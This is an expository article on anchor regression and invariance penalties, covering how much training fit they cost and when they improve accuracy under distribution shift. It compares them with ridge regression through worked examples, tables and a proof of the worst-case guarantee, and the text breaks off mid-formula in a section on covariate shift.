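# Stable residuals and out-of-distribution robustness: what they cost in training fit, and when they also improve held-out accuracy

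## Prediction on familiar data, on new data and on shifted data

Regression models predict a number, such as the level of creatinine in a patient's blood, from other measured quantities called covariates. An analyst fits the model to training data and then applies it in a new setting, such as a later year, another hospital or the output of another climate model. Its accuracy there depends on how much conditions have changed and on which regularities in the training data it uses, because only some of them still hold when conditions change.

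In *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022) predict CO2 forcing (the extra heating that carbon dioxide causes, in watts per square metre) from maps of surface temperature. A standard regression predicts too much forcing in simulations with a far hotter sun than any in its training data, and too little in simulations with a far colder one. Its errors grow with the size of the solar change. A fit whose errors did not vary with the sun would do better in those simulations but match the training data less closely. How much accuracy would such a fit lose under a normal sun, and are there cases where it would lose none or even predict better?

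### Terms

A residual is the observed outcome minus the model's prediction. If the observed forcing is 4 watts per square metre and the model predicts 5, the residual is −1. For a linear model with coefficients β, the residual is R = Y − Xβ. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared residuals, so residuals of 1, −1 and 2 give an MSE of 2. Ordinary least squares (OLS) gives the coefficients with the smallest MSE on the training data. With a single covariate, the fitted model is the best-fit line through a scatter plot.

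An environment is a group of observations collected under the same conditions. In a dataset from ten countries, for example, each country is one environment (Bühlmann, 2020, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*). An anchor is a variable, observed in training, that marks the source of the shifts. In the climate example it is the solar forcing, and in a medical dataset it could be the hospital label. Anchor regression, the method that uses this variable (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019, *Anchor regression*), requires that nothing else in the system influences the anchor. This is easier to accept for the sun than for some medical variables.

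A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable that affects both the covariates and the outcome. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger et al., 2025) uses an example from intensive care as motivation. Clinicians give vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, to severely ill patients, so vasopressor use is correlated with higher mortality. If the data do not record severity, it is the hidden confounder. The drug's effect on blood pressure should hold in any hospital, but its correlation with death can change with prescribing policy.

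A structural equation states how a variable gets its value from its causes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues work with a small system in which A is an anchor equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability and H is a hidden confounder:

X ← A + H + ε₁

Y ← X + 2H + ε₂

Here H and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, and raising H raises both. A shift intervention adds an amount to one or more variables, and the change spreads through the equations. In the example, it sets the contribution of A to 1.8, which raises X by 1.8 on average and therefore raises Y too, while the equation for Y stays unchanged.

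### Four meanings of "held-out"

Analysts usually judge a model on held-out data, meaning observations they did not use to fit it. The term covers at least four situations, and a method can predict better than its alternatives in one and worse in another.

- Same-distribution held-out data are fresh observations from the distribution that produced the training data, for instance new patients at the same hospitals under the same treatment policies.
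- New environments may resemble the training ones. Londschien and colleagues have nine intensive-care databases, six of which they call core. To test on one core database, they train on the other five.
- New environments may also be more extreme than any in training. The same study keeps three databases for evaluation only, as "truly out-of-distribution": a Chinese children's hospital, a Chinese hospital dataset limited to patients with suspected infections, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records.
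- The worst case over a set of shifts is the largest expected error that any shift in the set can produce. A robust method picks the coefficients b that minimise the maximum of E[(Y − Xb)²] over that set, the robustness set. If the set contains only the training distribution, the answer is OLS.

Unlike the other three cases, the worst case is not a dataset. In Bühlmann's example, the analyst has data from ten countries, but the robustness set contains every country in the world. Testing on a few more countries gives only a lower bound on the worst error. An upper bound requires an assumption about how the unseen environments differ from the seen ones.

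Random cross-validation, the usual way to estimate error, splits the observations at random into K parts (folds), fits the model K times with a different fold left out each time, and averages the errors on the omitted folds. It measures only same-distribution error, because every environment ends up on both sides of every split, unless it is tiny. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for OLS with Gaussian noise it estimates the average error across other training sets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the fitted model itself.

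Prediction error can differ greatly between familiar, new and shifted data. In *Beyond Group Splits*, Mudau, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026) predicted the remaining shelf life of avocados from 8,834 photographs of 426 fruits under three storage regimes, changing only how they split the data. When they split photographs at random, so that the same fruit could appear in both training and test data, the root mean squared error was 2.37 days. It rose to 3.12 days when they held out whole fruits, and to 5.18 days when they held out a whole storage regime. Guessing the average shelf life for every photograph gives an error of 4.68 days, so the model did worse than this baseline on an unseen regime. The largest errors came from cold storage, where fruits had 7.75 days left on average, compared with about 3 in the two warmer regimes.

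Leaving out whole environments in cross-validation gives a less biased but less precise estimate of accuracy in new environments. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested this on 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They trained four kinds of classifier on four sources, estimated their accuracy by cross-validation within those four, and compared the estimate with the accuracy on the fifth. They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged over diagnoses. Random cross-validation overestimated it by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the classifier. Leaving out one source at a time gave an average error between −0.03 and 0.004. These estimates usually varied more, though, and the study had only five sources. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer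 (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, rate the uncertainty of leave-one-centre-out estimates as very high when there are few centres.

When environments resemble one another, leaving some out of training is a weak test of how a model will perform in extreme ones. Londschien and colleagues doubt, for example, that validation on their core databases is a good guide to performance at the children's hospital. Validation can also be too pessimistic. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) show in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* that holding out whole blocks of a map underestimates a model's performance when the training points already cover the map at random. They treat interpolation and extrapolation as two ends of a continuum, which seems right for hospitals and climate models as well.

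In their climate study, Székely and colleagues report that their robustness penalty can improve out-of-sample performance compared with ridge regression. Their out-of-sample data come from climate models absent from training, so the claim concerns new environments and does not imply that the penalty would also do better on new data from the climate models used in training.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is the natural method to compare against, since it also accepts a worse training fit in the hope of better predictions. It minimises the squared residuals plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

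‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

The minimiser has a closed form:

β̂(λ) = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Setting λ = 0 gives OLS, and as λ goes to infinity, every coefficient except the intercept shrinks to zero. The result depends on the covariates' units, so they are usually standardised first, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes. For any positive λ, the inverse in the ridge formula exists even when XᵀX is not invertible. This matters for temperature maps, which can have more grid cells than observations.

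Ridge shrinks the OLS fit most along the directions (uncorrelated combinations of the covariates) in which the training data vary least and so hold the least information. It multiplies the fit along direction i by dᵢ²/(dᵢ² + λ), where dᵢ², an eigenvalue of XᵀX, measures how much the training data vary along that direction. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) derives this formula. With λ = 1, ridge keeps 99% of the fit along a direction with dᵢ² = 100 and 9% along one with dᵢ² = 0.1.

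This can reduce error because the expected squared error of a prediction, averaged over possible training sets, is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. No model can remove the noise. Bias is the systematic gap between the average prediction and the true mean, and variance measures how much predictions change from one training set to another. When the linear model is correct, OLS has no bias, but its variance is large along directions where the data barely vary. Ridge adds some bias but removes some of the variance.

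Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proved that a good trade always exists. Write σ² for the noise variance and αᵢ for the true coefficient along direction i. The expected squared distance between the ridge coefficients and the true ones is

σ² Σ dᵢ²/(dᵢ² + λ)² + λ² Σ αᵢ²/(dᵢ² + λ)²

where the first sum is variance and the second is squared bias. As λ rises from zero, the variance falls at once, with slope −2σ² Σ 1/dᵢ⁴. The squared bias starts out flat, because of the factor λ². So a small enough positive λ always beats OLS, and any λ below σ² divided by the largest αᵢ² will do.

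Take two covariates with correlation 0.9, true coefficients 2 and 1, and σ² = 0.1, scaled as Hoerl and Kennard do so that XᵀX is the correlation matrix. The two directions are the sum of the covariates, with d² = 1.9 and α² = 4.5, and their difference, with d² = 0.1 and α² = 0.5. The formula then gives:

| λ | Variance | Squared bias | Total coefficient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OLS) | 1.053 | 0 | 1.053 |
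| 0.02 | 0.746 | 0.014 | 0.760 |
| 0.1 | 0.298 | 0.136 | 0.434 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.948 | 0.979 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 1.637 | 1.652 |

Almost all of the OLS error comes from the difference direction, because when two covariates move together, the data contain little information about their separate effects. The theorem guarantees an improvement only up to λ = 0.022, but λ = 0.1 cuts the error by more than half. At λ = 2 the bias is large enough to make ridge worse than OLS.

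These figures are for errors in the coefficients. Prediction error on same-distribution data weights each direction by how much the data vary along it, so mistakes in the difference direction matter less. The slope argument still holds, but the gain is smaller, with the prediction error above the noise falling by about a quarter at λ = 0.1. The theorem also does not determine which λ to use, because the safe range depends on the unknown coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard said that no clear-cut automatic rule was possible.

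### Too few data, or data from the wrong distribution

Ridge corrects for having too little data. As observations accumulate from the same population, each dᵢ² grows in proportion to their number and the variance of OLS goes to zero, and so does ridge's benefit on same-distribution data. An invariance penalty penalises residuals that differ across environments or vary with the anchor. It corrects for having data from the wrong distribution, which remains a problem even with infinite data.

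In the small system with X, Y and H, OLS with unlimited training data gives X a coefficient of 5/3, although raising X by one unit raises Y by only one. This coefficient is best for the training distribution because a high X partly indicates a high H, which raises Y further. But when something other than H moves X, the change in X does not indicate a change in H, and each unit of shift in X changes the average residual by −2/3. The MSE is 3.67 on the training distribution and rises to 10.33 if a shift intervention sets the contribution of A to 4. More training data would not prevent this increase, because it would only make the estimate of 5/3 more precise.

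Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe this as a different type of "overfitting", to the training distribution itself rather than to a finite sample. Ridge penalizes the size of the coefficients, while an invariance penalty targets a pattern in the residuals, although ridge can also protect against certain shifts. In the small system, that pattern is already present in the training data, where the average OLS residual is −2/3 when A = 1 and +2/3 when A = −1. Both kinds of overfitting can occur together, as they do with the temperature maps of Székely and colleagues, who apply both penalties.

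## Anchor regression: penalising residuals that vary with the anchor

Rothenhäusler and colleagues split the residual R = Y − Xb in two. One part, written P_A R, is what a linear regression of R on the anchor A would predict. The other part, R − P_A R, is everything that the anchor does not explain. If the anchor is a hospital label, P_A R is just the average residual at the patient's hospital. Anchor regression picks the coefficients b that minimise

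E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²]

Here E averages over the training distribution, all variables have mean zero, and γ sets the weight on the anchor-explained part. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the MSE, and the objective is equal to

E[R²] + (γ − 1) E[(P_A R)²]

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) uses this form. The first term is the ordinary training error and the second is the invariance penalty.

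When the anchor is a set of environment labels, the objective becomes easier to read. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes it as

Σ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ Σ wₑ μₑ(b)²

where wₑ is the share of the data from environment e, μₑ(b) is the mean residual there, and σₑ²(b) is the variance of the residuals around that mean. Suppose there are two hospitals with two patients each, and two candidate models:

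| | Residuals at hospital 1 | Residuals at hospital 2 | Variance within hospitals | Average squared mean residual | MSE (γ = 1) | Objective at γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3, 1 | −1, −3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| Model 2 | 3, −2 | 2, −3 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Model 1 has the lower MSE, so OLS would select it. But its predictions average 2 too low at hospital 1 and 2 too high at hospital 2, and its average error could be larger at a third hospital. Model 2 fits individual patients worse, but its average error at each hospital is 0.5. Anchor regression selects Model 2 for any γ above 1.4.

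The penalty depends only on the average residual in each environment. If the residuals at one hospital averaged zero but were far more scattered than elsewhere, the extra scatter would not increase the penalty. For a continuous anchor such as solar forcing, the method penalises only the linear dependence of the residuals on the anchor.

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) shows that with exactly two environments, the penalty depends only on the difference between their mean residuals. This difference is weighted by γw₁w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the environments' shares of the data. The weight is 0.25γ if the environments are the same size, but only about 0.01γ if one supplies 1% of the data. A small environment, such as a small hospital, can therefore have almost no influence on the fit. For unbalanced data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise weighting all environments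 equally so that a few large ones do not dominate the penalty.

### From γ = 0 to instrumental variables

At γ = 0 the objective omits the anchor-explained part, so the fit uses only differences between patients at the same hospital. This is called partialling out the anchor, or adjusting for it. At γ = 1 the objective is the MSE and the fit is OLS. As γ goes to infinity, anchor regression converges to the instrumental-variables (IV) solution.

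An instrument is a variable that influences the covariates, is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the covariates. The standard way to use one is two-stage least squares, in which the analyst regresses the covariates on the instrument and then regresses the outcome on the fitted values. The second regression uses only the variation in the covariates that came from the instrument, so the hidden confounder cannot distort it. In the small system from the previous section, A is a valid instrument, and the coefficient on X falls from 2 at γ = 0 to 5/3 at γ = 1 and approaches the causal effect, 1, as γ goes to infinity.

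With fewer anchors than covariates, many coefficient vectors can remove the anchor-explained part completely, so two-stage least squares has no unique solution. The limit of anchor regression is still unique, because it is the vector with the lowest training MSE among all those that remove the anchor-explained part. Jakobsen and Peters (2020) point out in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* that anchor regression is also well defined at finite γ in this case, as long as the covariates are not collinear. In the climate example, which is an extreme case, the sun is the only anchor, so complete invariance puts one linear constraint on a whole map of coefficients.

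With more anchors than covariates, it may be impossible to remove the anchor-explained part of the residuals. For example, ten countries give nine differences in mean residual, but three covariates give only three coefficients to remove them. If the anchor-explained part can't be fully removed, the objective grows without bound as γ rises, whatever the coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a rank condition on the covariances of the anchor with X and Y for checking whether full removal is possible.

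### Fitting the model

Any least-squares program can fit anchor regression after a simple transformation of the data. Let Π be the matrix that projects onto the anchor. For hospital labels, it replaces each patient's value with the hospital's mean. The analyst centres the data, computes

X̃ = X + (√γ − 1)ΠX and Ỹ = Y + (√γ − 1)ΠY

and runs OLS of Ỹ on X̃. This works because the transformed residual is (R − ΠR) + √γ ΠR. These two pieces are orthogonal, so the squared length is ‖R − ΠR‖² + γ‖ΠR‖², which is the sample version of the objective.

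With γ = 4, the transformation doubles the distance between each hospital's average and the overall mean, and leaves differences between patients at the same hospital unchanged. If a patient's creatinine is 13 units above the overall mean and their hospital's average is 10 above it, the transformed value is 23 above it (2 × 10 + 3). Rothenhäusler and colleagues interpret the transformed data as artificially perturbed, so anchor regression amounts to OLS on a dataset with exaggerated differences between hospitals. They warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid.

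Adding a ridge term λ‖b‖² turns the problem into ridge regression on the transformed data, with the solution

b̂ = (X̃ᵀX̃ + λI)⁻¹X̃ᵀỸ

Székely and colleagues fit their temperature maps this way. At γ = 1 the formula is ordinary ridge regression, so they can hold λ fixed (at 10,000 in the solar example) and compare γ = 1 with γ = 100, changing only the strength of the invariance penalty. When covariates outnumber observations, Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead add a lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many coefficients to zero.

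The fitted model predicts with Xb, so the analyst needs the anchor only in training. A hospital that was not in the training data can therefore use the model. If the regression included the hospital label as a covariate instead, it would have no coefficient for the new hospital.

### The worst-case guarantee

The main argument for this particular penalty is a theorem that equates it with a worst-case error. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the data come from a linear structural model. It stacks the covariates, the outcome and the hidden variables into one vector:

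(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + MA + ε

The matrix B holds the effects of these variables on one another, and M holds the effects of the anchor on each of them. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of A. The model allows feedback loops, as long as I − B is invertible, which means that the equations have exactly one solution:

(X, Y, H) = (I − B)⁻¹(MA + ε)

A shift intervention replaces the anchor's contribution MA with some other vector v. It leaves B and the distribution of the noise unchanged. Write E_v for the expectation after the shift. Theorem 1 states that for every b,

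E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²] = sup E_v[R²] over all shifts v in C(γ)

The left side is the anchor regression objective, which the analyst can estimate from training data. The right side is the largest expected squared error that any shift in the robustness set C(γ) can cause. A shift v belongs to C(γ) if, for every direction u,

(u·v)² ≤ γ E[(u·MA)²]

This means that, along every direction, the squared size of the shift is at most γ times the average squared size of the training shifts.

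The proof takes five steps.

1. The residual is a linear combination of X and Y, which are themselves linear in noise plus shift. So R = w·(ε + v) for some vector w that depends only on b and B. Each entry of w is the change in the residual when the corresponding variable shifts by one unit.
2. Square this and take the expectation. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the cross term vanishes and E_v[R²] = E[(w·ε)²] + (w·v)².
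3. In the training data the shift is MA, so R = w·ε + w·MA. The noise is uncorrelated with A, so regressing R on A recovers exactly the second term. Hence P_A R = w·MA and R − P_A R = w·ε. The first term in step 2 is therefore E[(R − P_A R)²], and no shift can change it.
4. Apply the definition of C(γ) in the direction u = w. It gives (w·v)² ≤ γ E[(w·MA)²] = γ E[(P_A R)²], so no shift in the set can raise the error above the objective.
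5. Some shift reaches this bound. Let K = γ M E[AAᵀ]Mᵀ. Londschien gives the shift explicitly as v = Kw/√(wᵀKw). It lies in C(γ), and its contribution (w·v)² is wᵀKw, which equals γ E[(P_A R)²]. If wᵀKw is zero, no shift in the set affects the residual and the bound holds trivially.

Since the two sides agree for every b, the coefficients that minimise the objective also minimise the worst-case error. Finding them requires no shifted data, because under the structural model a large shift changes the residual in the same way as a small one. The result also holds for random shifts if their average squared size along each direction stays within the same limit. At γ = 1, it implies that OLS is the best linear predictor in the worst case over shifts no larger than typical training ones.

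Londschien shows that the noise only has to be uncorrelated with the anchor, not independent of it, since step 3 uses nothing more. Noise levels can therefore differ between environments, for example if one hospital has less precise laboratory equipment. However, E_v then averages over the noise of all training environments, so the guarantee can understate the error at that hospital even when it covers the shift there.

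Ridge regression also has a worst-case interpretation. Suppose that after training, each covariate gains extra independent measurement error with mean zero and variance at most λ/n, where n is the number of training observations. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that the expected squared error then rises by the sum, over covariates, of the error variance times the squared coefficient. This increase is at most (λ/n)‖b‖², the ridge penalty per observation. It adds to the increase from a shift, so the two penalties together correspond to the worst case when measurement error and shifts both occur.

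These results hold with unlimited data. In a finite sample, the mean residual of a small environment is noisy, and its square is too large on average by σₑ²/nₑ, where nₑ is the number of observations in the environment. Raising γ then also raises the weight on the variance within environments, which the analyst did not intend. Londschien calculates that with equally large environments, the effective γ can never exceed nₑ. With ten patients per hospital, a γ of 1,000 therefore acts like a γ of about 10. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also bound how far the worst-case error of their lasso version can exceed the best achievable error. This bound shrinks as the smallest environment grows, rather than as the total number of observations grows.

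### The shape of the robustness set

C(γ) is an ellipsoid centred on zero, longest in the directions in which the training environments differed most. Its length in every direction grows in proportion to √γ, so raising γ enlarges it without changing its shape. Székely and colleagues train on changes in the solar constant of at most 6 watts per square metre and test on changes of 25, which are about 4.2 times as large. For the guarantee to cover the test simulations, γ must be at least the square of that ratio, about 17. They use γ = 100, which covers shifts ten times the typical size in training.

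The ellipsoid's shape depends on average squared shifts, so it can poorly match the shifts an analyst fears. Londschien constructs an example with two covariates. In 90% of the data the environment shifts the first covariate by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% it shifts the second covariate by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the first covariate and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for the second, so the ellipsoid is a circle. To cover the rare shift of 3, γ must be at least 9/0.9 = 10. But this also protects against shifts of 3 in the first covariate, which never moved by more than 1 in training, and this reduces accuracy in the common environments. He proposes penalising the average over only the worst environments, which changes the shape of the set.

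The robustness set can also be a flat ellipsoid. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a single anchor raises the first covariate by 1 and the hidden confounder by 2, so the theorem covers only shifts that move the two variables in that ratio. The set is then a line segment, and a larger γ only lengthens it. A second anchor that moves the covariate alone would widen the segment into an ellipse, which is a reason to use more anchors. But any anchor whose shifts will not recur after training makes the predictions more conservative than necessary.

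### Anchors that affect the outcome directly

A hospital label is rarely a valid instrument. Some hospitals may admit sicker patients, which changes the hidden confounder, or calibrate their equipment differently, which changes the recorded outcome directly. Anchor regression allows for both, because the matrix M can contain effects on X, Y and H, and the proof holds whichever of these are zero. With one variable of each kind, Rothenhäusler and colleagues count 512 possible causal graphs in their model class. The guarantee covers shifts in the outcome or the confounder, as long as they resemble those the anchor caused in training.

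The analyst can no longer interpret the coefficients causally. If A moved H instead of X in the small system, the coefficient would approach 3 for large γ, although the causal effect would still be 1. This does not harm prediction, because 3 is the coefficient that makes the residuals insensitive to changes in H. In Rothenhäusler and colleagues' example of shifts in the confounder, the true causal effect predicted worse than OLS at every size of shift. Bühlmann explains that causal coefficients minimise the worst-case error over arbitrarily strong changes in the covariates, as long as the environment neither acts directly on the outcome nor changes the mechanism that links the outcome to the covariates.

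An analyst can interpret the coefficients causally without knowing that the anchor is a valid instrument in one case, when the coefficients at γ = 0 equal those in the limit of large γ. The coefficients are then the same for every γ, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that they are the total causal effects of the covariates and that there is no hidden confounding. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the graph has no feedback loops and that some anchor acts on each covariate.

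### The same estimator in econometrics

Econometricians already knew the formula under another name. In the 1950s Henri Theil introduced k-class estimators, a family with a parameter κ that includes OLS at κ = 0 and two-stage least squares at κ = 1. When the anchor itself is not among the predictors, anchor regression is the k-class estimator with

κ = 1 − 1/γ

so γ = 5 corresponds to κ = 0.8 and γ = 100 to κ = 0.99. According to *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025), Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed their estimator unaware of this family. Their paper credits Martin Emil Jakobsen with noticing the connection.

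Econometricians use this formula to estimate causal effects, so they usually want κ to approach 1 as the data grow, and they use values below 1 mainly to stabilise estimates from small samples or weak instruments. In anchor regression, the analyst keeps γ finite even with unlimited data, because the shifts to guard against are finite. Jakobsen and Peters extend the worst-case guarantee to general k-class estimators, including those that use some of the anchors as predictors, for any fixed κ in [0, 1). The guarantee holds even if the data do not determine the causal coefficients, but it does not cover methods that compute κ from the data, as several popular k-class estimators do. In econometrics, *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation* (2024) likewise describes k-class estimators as optimal for prediction under bounded shifts, and the IV estimator as optimal under unbounded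 ones.

### Shifts that the theorem does not cover

The most important gap is that C(γ) has no width in directions where the training environments never differed, however large γ is. Protection in one direction can even increase the risk in another. In the small system, a one-unit shift in X changes the residual by 1 − b, and a one-unit shift in H changes it by 3 − b. As γ rises and b falls from 5/3 towards 1, the sensitivity to X falls towards zero, but the sensitivity to H grows from 4/3 towards 2. If only X moved in training and H moves later, anchor regression will do worse than OLS.

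No method can fully solve this problem with the training data alone. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study a linear model in which environments shift only the covariates. The training data determine the causal coefficients only along directions in which the covariates moved. Along other directions, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and each implies a different error after a shift. The best an analyst can do is minimise the worst error over all the coefficients that remain possible. Kostin and colleagues prove that anchor regression and similar methods do not achieve this minimum, and fall far short of it when the unseen shifts are large.

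A poorly measured anchor causes a milder version of the same gap. Oberst and colleagues study the case where the analyst observes only a noisy proxy for the anchor, such as a crude index of socioeconomic status. With a single anchor, let ρ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor itself. The limit on the squared shift is then 1 + (γ − 1)ρ times the training average, instead of γ times. With γ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, this is 3 instead of 5. An analyst who knew ρ could compensate with a larger γ, but ρ generally cannot be estimated from the data. With several anchors, the noise also changes the shape of the ellipsoid, and a larger γ cannot restore it. In directions to which the proxy does not respond, the fit offers no more protection than OLS. If a second proxy with independent noise is available, and both proxies respond to every direction in which the anchor varies, a modified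 penalty given by Oberst and colleagues recovers the original guarantee.

The theorem also requires the matrix B to stay the same, so it covers additions to variables but not changes in how they affect one another. In the vasopressor example, giving every patient a slightly higher dose is a shift, but reserving the drug for the sickest patients changes the effect of severity on the dose, and so changes an entry of B. The residual then responds differently to the noise, so the first term in step 2 of the proof differs from the one in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues leave such changes to future work, along with changes in the noise and interventions that fix a variable at a set value.

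Finally, the proof relies on linearity from its first step. In a nonlinear system, the effect of a shift on the residual can depend on the system's current state, so the effects of small shifts in training may not predict the effect of a large one. An analyst can still replace Xb with the output of a nonlinear model and penalise the part of its residuals that the anchor explains. Londschien and colleagues do this with boosted decision trees, and Londschien also does it with a neural network. But the set of shifts that such a model protects against is no longer easy to describe. Rothenhäusler and colleagues only conjecture that the nonlinear version behaves much like the linear one, so its robustness has to be tested by experiment.

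## What robustness costs on unshifted data, and when it costs nothing

With unlimited data, OLS by definition has the smallest error on the training distribution, so anchor regression with γ above 1 can at best match it there. For any coefficients b, the loss follows from

E[(Y − Xb)²] = E[(Y − Xb_OLS)²] + E[(Xb − Xb_OLS)²]

The cross term is zero because OLS residuals are uncorrelated with the covariates. The last term is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on the training distribution. A robust model therefore has only slightly higher error than OLS there if it predicts almost the same values, even if its coefficients are very different. For example, neighbouring cells of a temperature map usually warm and cool together, so moving weight from one cell to the other hardly changes the predictions.

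The loss of accuracy on unshifted data can still be large. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that this can happen when predicting with causal coefficients, but they also point out that the error of OLS can be arbitrarily high after an intervention. Which risk matters more depends on the size of the shift.

### The cost at each size of shift

The small system from the earlier sections, where A, H and the noise terms all have variance 1, is simple enough to calculate the whole trade-off:

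X ← A + H + ε₁

Y ← X + 2H + ε₂

Write c = b − 1 for the distance between the fitted coefficient and the causal effect, which is 1. Substituting the two equations into the residual gives

Y − bX = −cA − cε₁ + (2 − c)H + ε₂

The anchor-explained part is −cA, with mean square c². The other terms have mean square c² + (2 − c)² + 1, which simplifies to 2c² − 4c + 5. Anchor regression therefore minimises

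2c² − 4c + 5 + γc²

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = 2/(2 + γ), so the coefficient is

b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ)

Now suppose that a shift intervention replaces A with a fixed value t in the equation for X. The mean residual becomes −ct, and the mean squared error becomes

c²t² + 2c² − 4c + 5

On the training distribution t² = 1, because A is always 1 or −1.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 (OLS) | γ = 5 | γ → ∞ (IV) |
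|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient b | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Error at t = 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| Error on the training distribution | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Error at t = 1.8 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| Error at t = 4 | 19.00 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

On the training distribution, the error with γ = 5 is 12% higher than that of OLS, and the error of the IV solution is 36% higher. At t = 4, the error with γ = 5 is roughly half that of OLS. The IV solution has the same error at every t because it does not use the information X carries about H. Using that information lowers the error as long as X varies mostly for the same reasons as in training.

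At t = 0 the anchor no longer affects X, and OLS fits worse than γ = 0 by 0.22 because it also accounts for the shifts in the training data. "Unshifted" can mean either that the anchor has no effect on X or that the data follow the training distribution, and OLS is optimal only in the second case.

Two fits with values c₁ and c₂ have equal errors when

t² = 4/(c₁ + c₂) − 2

OLS predicts better than γ = 0 once t² exceeds 0.4. γ = 5 predicts better than OLS above t² = 2.2, a shift about 1.5 times the size of those in training. The IV solution predicts better than γ = 5 above t² = 12, a shift about 3.5 times the size of those in training. If the choice is only between OLS and the IV solution, the IV solution is better above t² = 4.

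The worst-case guarantee for γ = 5 covers every shift with t² up to 5. At t² = 5, the γ = 5 solution has an error of 4.43, compared with 5.44 for OLS and 5.00 for the IV solution. But OLS has lower error than the γ = 5 solution when t² is below 2.2. If most future shifts are small, the method with the lowest worst-case error can have a higher average error than OLS.

An analyst who knew t exactly would set γ = t² and get an error of 5 − 4/(2 + t²). At t = 4 this is 4.78, only slightly below the IV solution's 5.00. Tuning γ therefore matters most for moderate shifts, where OLS and the IV solution both have errors noticeably above the best achievable.

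A little robustness is cheap. The loss on the training distribution relative to OLS is

(4/3) × ((γ − 1)/(γ + 2))²

which starts out flat at γ = 1, while the sensitivity to shifts falls at once. At γ = 2 the loss is only 0.08, but the error at t = 4 drops from 10.33 to 7.50. Hoerl and Kennard's argument for ridge regression has the same form, and it applies to anchor regression in general because the loss depends on the square of the change in predictions. The exceptions are problems where the penalty has nothing to correct.

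### What makes the price high or low

Two features of the system determine the price of complete invariance. Let the hidden confounder enter the outcome with coefficient h instead of 2, and let the anchor take the values a and −a instead of 1 and −1. The same calculation gives c = h/(2 + γa²), and the gap between the IV solution and OLS on the training distribution is

h²/(2 + a²)

With h = 2 and a = 1, this is the 1.33 from the table. Halving the confounder's influence reduces it to 0.33. Keeping h at 2 but tripling the size of the training shifts reduces it to 0.36. When the training environments already differ a lot, a high X is poor evidence of a high H, so OLS can gain little from the confounder and stays close to the causal coefficient.

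### When every γ gives the same fit

If h = 0, there is no hidden confounding and c = 0 for every γ, so robustness does not worsen the fit on unshifted data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call coefficients "anchor stable" if they are the same at every γ. Coefficients are anchor stable if the fit at γ = 0 matches the limit for large γ, because coefficients that minimise both terms of the objective also minimise every weighted sum of them.

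Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the coefficients are anchor stable and the anchor-explained part can be removed completely, the error stays at its training level under shifts of any size in the directions in which the anchor moved the system. They also prove that, under these conditions, OLS fitted to the shifted data would return the same coefficients. Because OLS is already robust in this case, the penalty neither worsens the fit on unshifted data nor adds robustness.

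In a finite sample the two extreme fits never agree exactly, so the analyst has to judge whether they differ by more than sampling error. The comparison is not very informative when the anchor only weakly affects the covariates, because the IV estimate is then so imprecise that it is compatible with almost any fit.

Even without hidden confounding, robustness can increase training error if the anchor acts directly on the outcome. If X = A + ε₁ and Y = X + A + ε₂, the coefficient on X is 1 at γ = 0, 1.5 for OLS and 2 as γ → ∞. The error on the training distribution rises from 1.5 for OLS to 2 for the fully invariant fit.

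The linear model also has to be correct. Suppose Y = X² and the analyst fits a straight line. The best slope is 1 if X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 3 if X is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Changing the distribution of X changes the best line, even though nothing is confounded and the relationship between X and Y stays the same.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a more general result for correct models. If a shift changes only the distribution of the covariates, then for a large class of problems maximum likelihood on the training data alone is optimal for the shifted data. No other algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood is simply OLS. Its excess error on the shifted data is of order

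Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

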